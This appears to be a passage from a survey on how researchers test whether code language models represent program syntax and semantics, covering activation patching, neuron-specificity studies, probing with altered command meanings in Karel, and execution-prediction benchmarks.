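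Tests of whether a model uses information can also depend heavily on the experimenter's choices. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make code models write in a particular language, such as Python. They ranked components by how much removing each one mattered and kept the top few. They then transplanted the activations of a smaller selection from a run on one language into a run on another, for example from Rust into Python, and checked whether this shifted the model's next-token probabilities towards Rust more than random sets of components did. When they kept 12 components, the selection passed this test in 1 of 15 combinations of model and language. When they kept 40, it passed in 6, including that one. The measured size of the language preference also fell from about 1.6 to 0.01 when they replaced their purpose-built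 prompts with ordinary code. A single negative result from such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use something.

### Constructs and their keywords

A network that seems to detect loops might only be detecting the word `for`. Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, tried to distinguish the two cases in a small transformer that OpenAI trained on Python. The model is sparse, meaning most neurons output exactly zero on any given input, so it is fairly clear which ones respond.

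Wilam generated code that combined each of 43 syntactic constructs with built-in objects such as `print` and `list`, and kept the neurons that responded to a construct regardless of the object used with it. Wilam then showed the model each construct's keyword without the construct itself, in a string, a comment, a longer name, a dictionary key or printed text. A neuron that responded to `break` as a statement but not to `"for break results"` counted as specific to the construct.

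Up to 62.5% of the most active neurons are specific in this sense. This headline figure represents 10 out of 16 neurons in one layer at the highest activation threshold, spread over six simple statements such as `import`, `break` and `pass`. For the 18 other constructs with keywords, the figure is 32 out of 55, or 58%. For built-in objects it is 0 out of 36, which suggests that the specific neurons are not just noise. At the lowest threshold, the figures in the same layer are 30% for the six simple statements, 9% for the other constructs and 3% for built-in objects.

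This is decent evidence that the model distinguishes some statements from their keywords, which a plain word count can't do. But a `for` loop also contains the word `in`, a colon and an indented block, and Wilam's comparison prompts include only the keyword, so a neuron that responds to the colon and the indentation would count as specific to loops. The result for `pass`, which is a complete statement by itself, is less open to this objection. Wilam also reports 1,276 pairs of constructs and objects, although 43 × 63 is 2,709, so the tests may have covered fewer than half of the combinations.

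Wilam studied what the neurons respond to, but didn't switch any off to test whether the model needs them, and acknowledges that some may have no function in the model.

### Tracking the state of a running program

Everything tested so far in this section concerns form. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses a standard definition of meaning from the theory of programming languages. A trace is the sequence of states a program passes through on one input, and the program's meaning is the collection of all its traces. When `indexOf` searches the array [4, 7] for 7, `i` is first 0 and then 1, and the method returns 1. If `==` is changed to `!=`, the trace ends immediately and the method returns 0.

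Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. Each program has six to ten commands and no loops or branches. Before each program, the training text shows five starting grids and the resulting grids, but never the states in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new pairs of grids.

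They then trained probes on the model's vectors while it wrote a program. The probes predicted where the robot would be at that point in the program, which way it would face and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The most flexible probe scored 82.3%. During the second half of training, probe scores rose almost in step with the share of correct programs.

The vectors might merely list the commands so far, and the probe might learn to execute them. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. In the "flip" version, the commands for turning left and right swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, every command takes another command's meaning; for example, `move` turns the robot left. They ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to predict the new states from the original vectors. If the vectors held only a list of commands, a probe should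 learn the new rules as easily as the old ones.

| Probe | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Jin and Rinard's control changes only what the commands do and keeps the structure of the programs, so it suits the question better than random labels. The original meaning is always easier to extract than the changed one. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents some of the program's meaning, and that training on text alone can therefore produce such representations.

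But the gaps are small compared with the scores. With the most flexible probe, flipping left and right lowers the score by 1.7 points, so that probe can compute most of the answer under either set of rules. This gap should be small even if the vectors do contain the state, because a flexible probe can learn to reflect the robot's path. The adversarial gap is larger, but that version is also a harder task. In the original language, the two commands that handle markers never affect the robot's position or direction, while in the adversarial version four of the five commands turn the robot.

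The prompt could also explain part of the gap. It includes the final grids, and a vector that kept the robot's final position would help a probe predict the states shortly before the end. That hint is correct only under the original rules. Testing on programs that don't produce the final grids in the prompt would remove the hint.

### Predicting outputs and intermediate values

A more direct approach is to ask a model what a program does. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) did so with 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly contest solutions. The models had no tools and could not run the code. For each case, they had to predict the program's final output on two inputs, one leading to a short run and the other to a longer run, and the exact values of several variables at two points in the longer run. In one case, the short run goes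 through a loop five times and the longer run 1,002 times.

| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
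| Qwen3.8-27B, high reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models would probably score higher, but the difference between results with and without reasoning is still informative. A model with reasoning on can write out the steps before answering, while a model with it off has to work out nearly everything in its internal vectors, which is closer to what an embedding has to do. These results suggest that the models can often determine what a program does when they reason, but that very little of that ability is available without the written steps.

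We can't tell from a correct answer whether a model followed each step, found a formula for the result or recognised a well-known algorithm. In the best setting, all the requested variable values after the loop were right in 63.5% of cases, compared with 77.0% for the final output of the same run. This could mean that models sometimes find the answer without tracking every variable, but the two tasks also differ in format and in how many values have to be right.

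Cyclomatic complexity had no consistent link with errors. The researchers separately tested the 94 combinations of model, program collection and task that had enough variation. Twelve showed more errors on complex programs at the 5% significance level, and about five would do so by chance. None of the 29 combinations that concerned the output of long runs showed this link. Cyclomatic complexity, the structural property that embedding studies test most often, is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a program's behaviour is to work out.

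### Stronger and weaker senses of "understanding"

Researchers who say that a model understands code may have quite different things in mind, and the tests that could support them differ too.

| What "the model understands P" might mean | What it would require | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The vectors preserve P | Programs with different values of P get different vectors | Any probe, on new programs, against suitable baselines |
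| The vectors make P easy to use | A simple probe learns P from few examples, and more easily than from word counts or length | Description length, compared between the vectors and simple features |
| The model distinguishes P from its usual signs in the text | Its response follows the construct when the keyword appears without it | Comparison prompts, as in CSP-Atlas |
| The model uses P | Removing or changing P alters its output more than a random change does | Removal tests and changes along a concept's direction |
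| The model represents what programs do | Its vectors contain the states of a running program, beyond what a probe can compute from the commands | Probes for program state, with altered meanings as a control |
| The model can work out what programs do | It gives the right outputs and intermediate values for new programs and inputs | Execution prediction |

A model can satisfy a later row without satisfying the earlier ones. It can predict outputs correctly even when no simple probe finds the intermediate values in its vectors, and its vectors can contain values that it never uses. A model can also get better at predicting execution without getting better at practical coding tasks. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* cites an experiment by Meta in which training a model on records of running Python programs raised its score for predicting outputs from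 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, the model scored 18.4% on fixing real software problems, compared with 18.6% for a model trained without those records.

The last row can't apply directly to code2vec, doc2vec or either ast2vec, because none of them takes a program's input or predicts its output. But an experimenter could train a classifier to predict a program's output from its vector and an input, then test it on new programs. The test set should include pairs such as `indexOf` with `==` and with `!=`, whose texts are almost identical. A classifier that relied on names, length or the shape of the tree would give both versions the same answer and get at least one wrong whenever their outputs differ.
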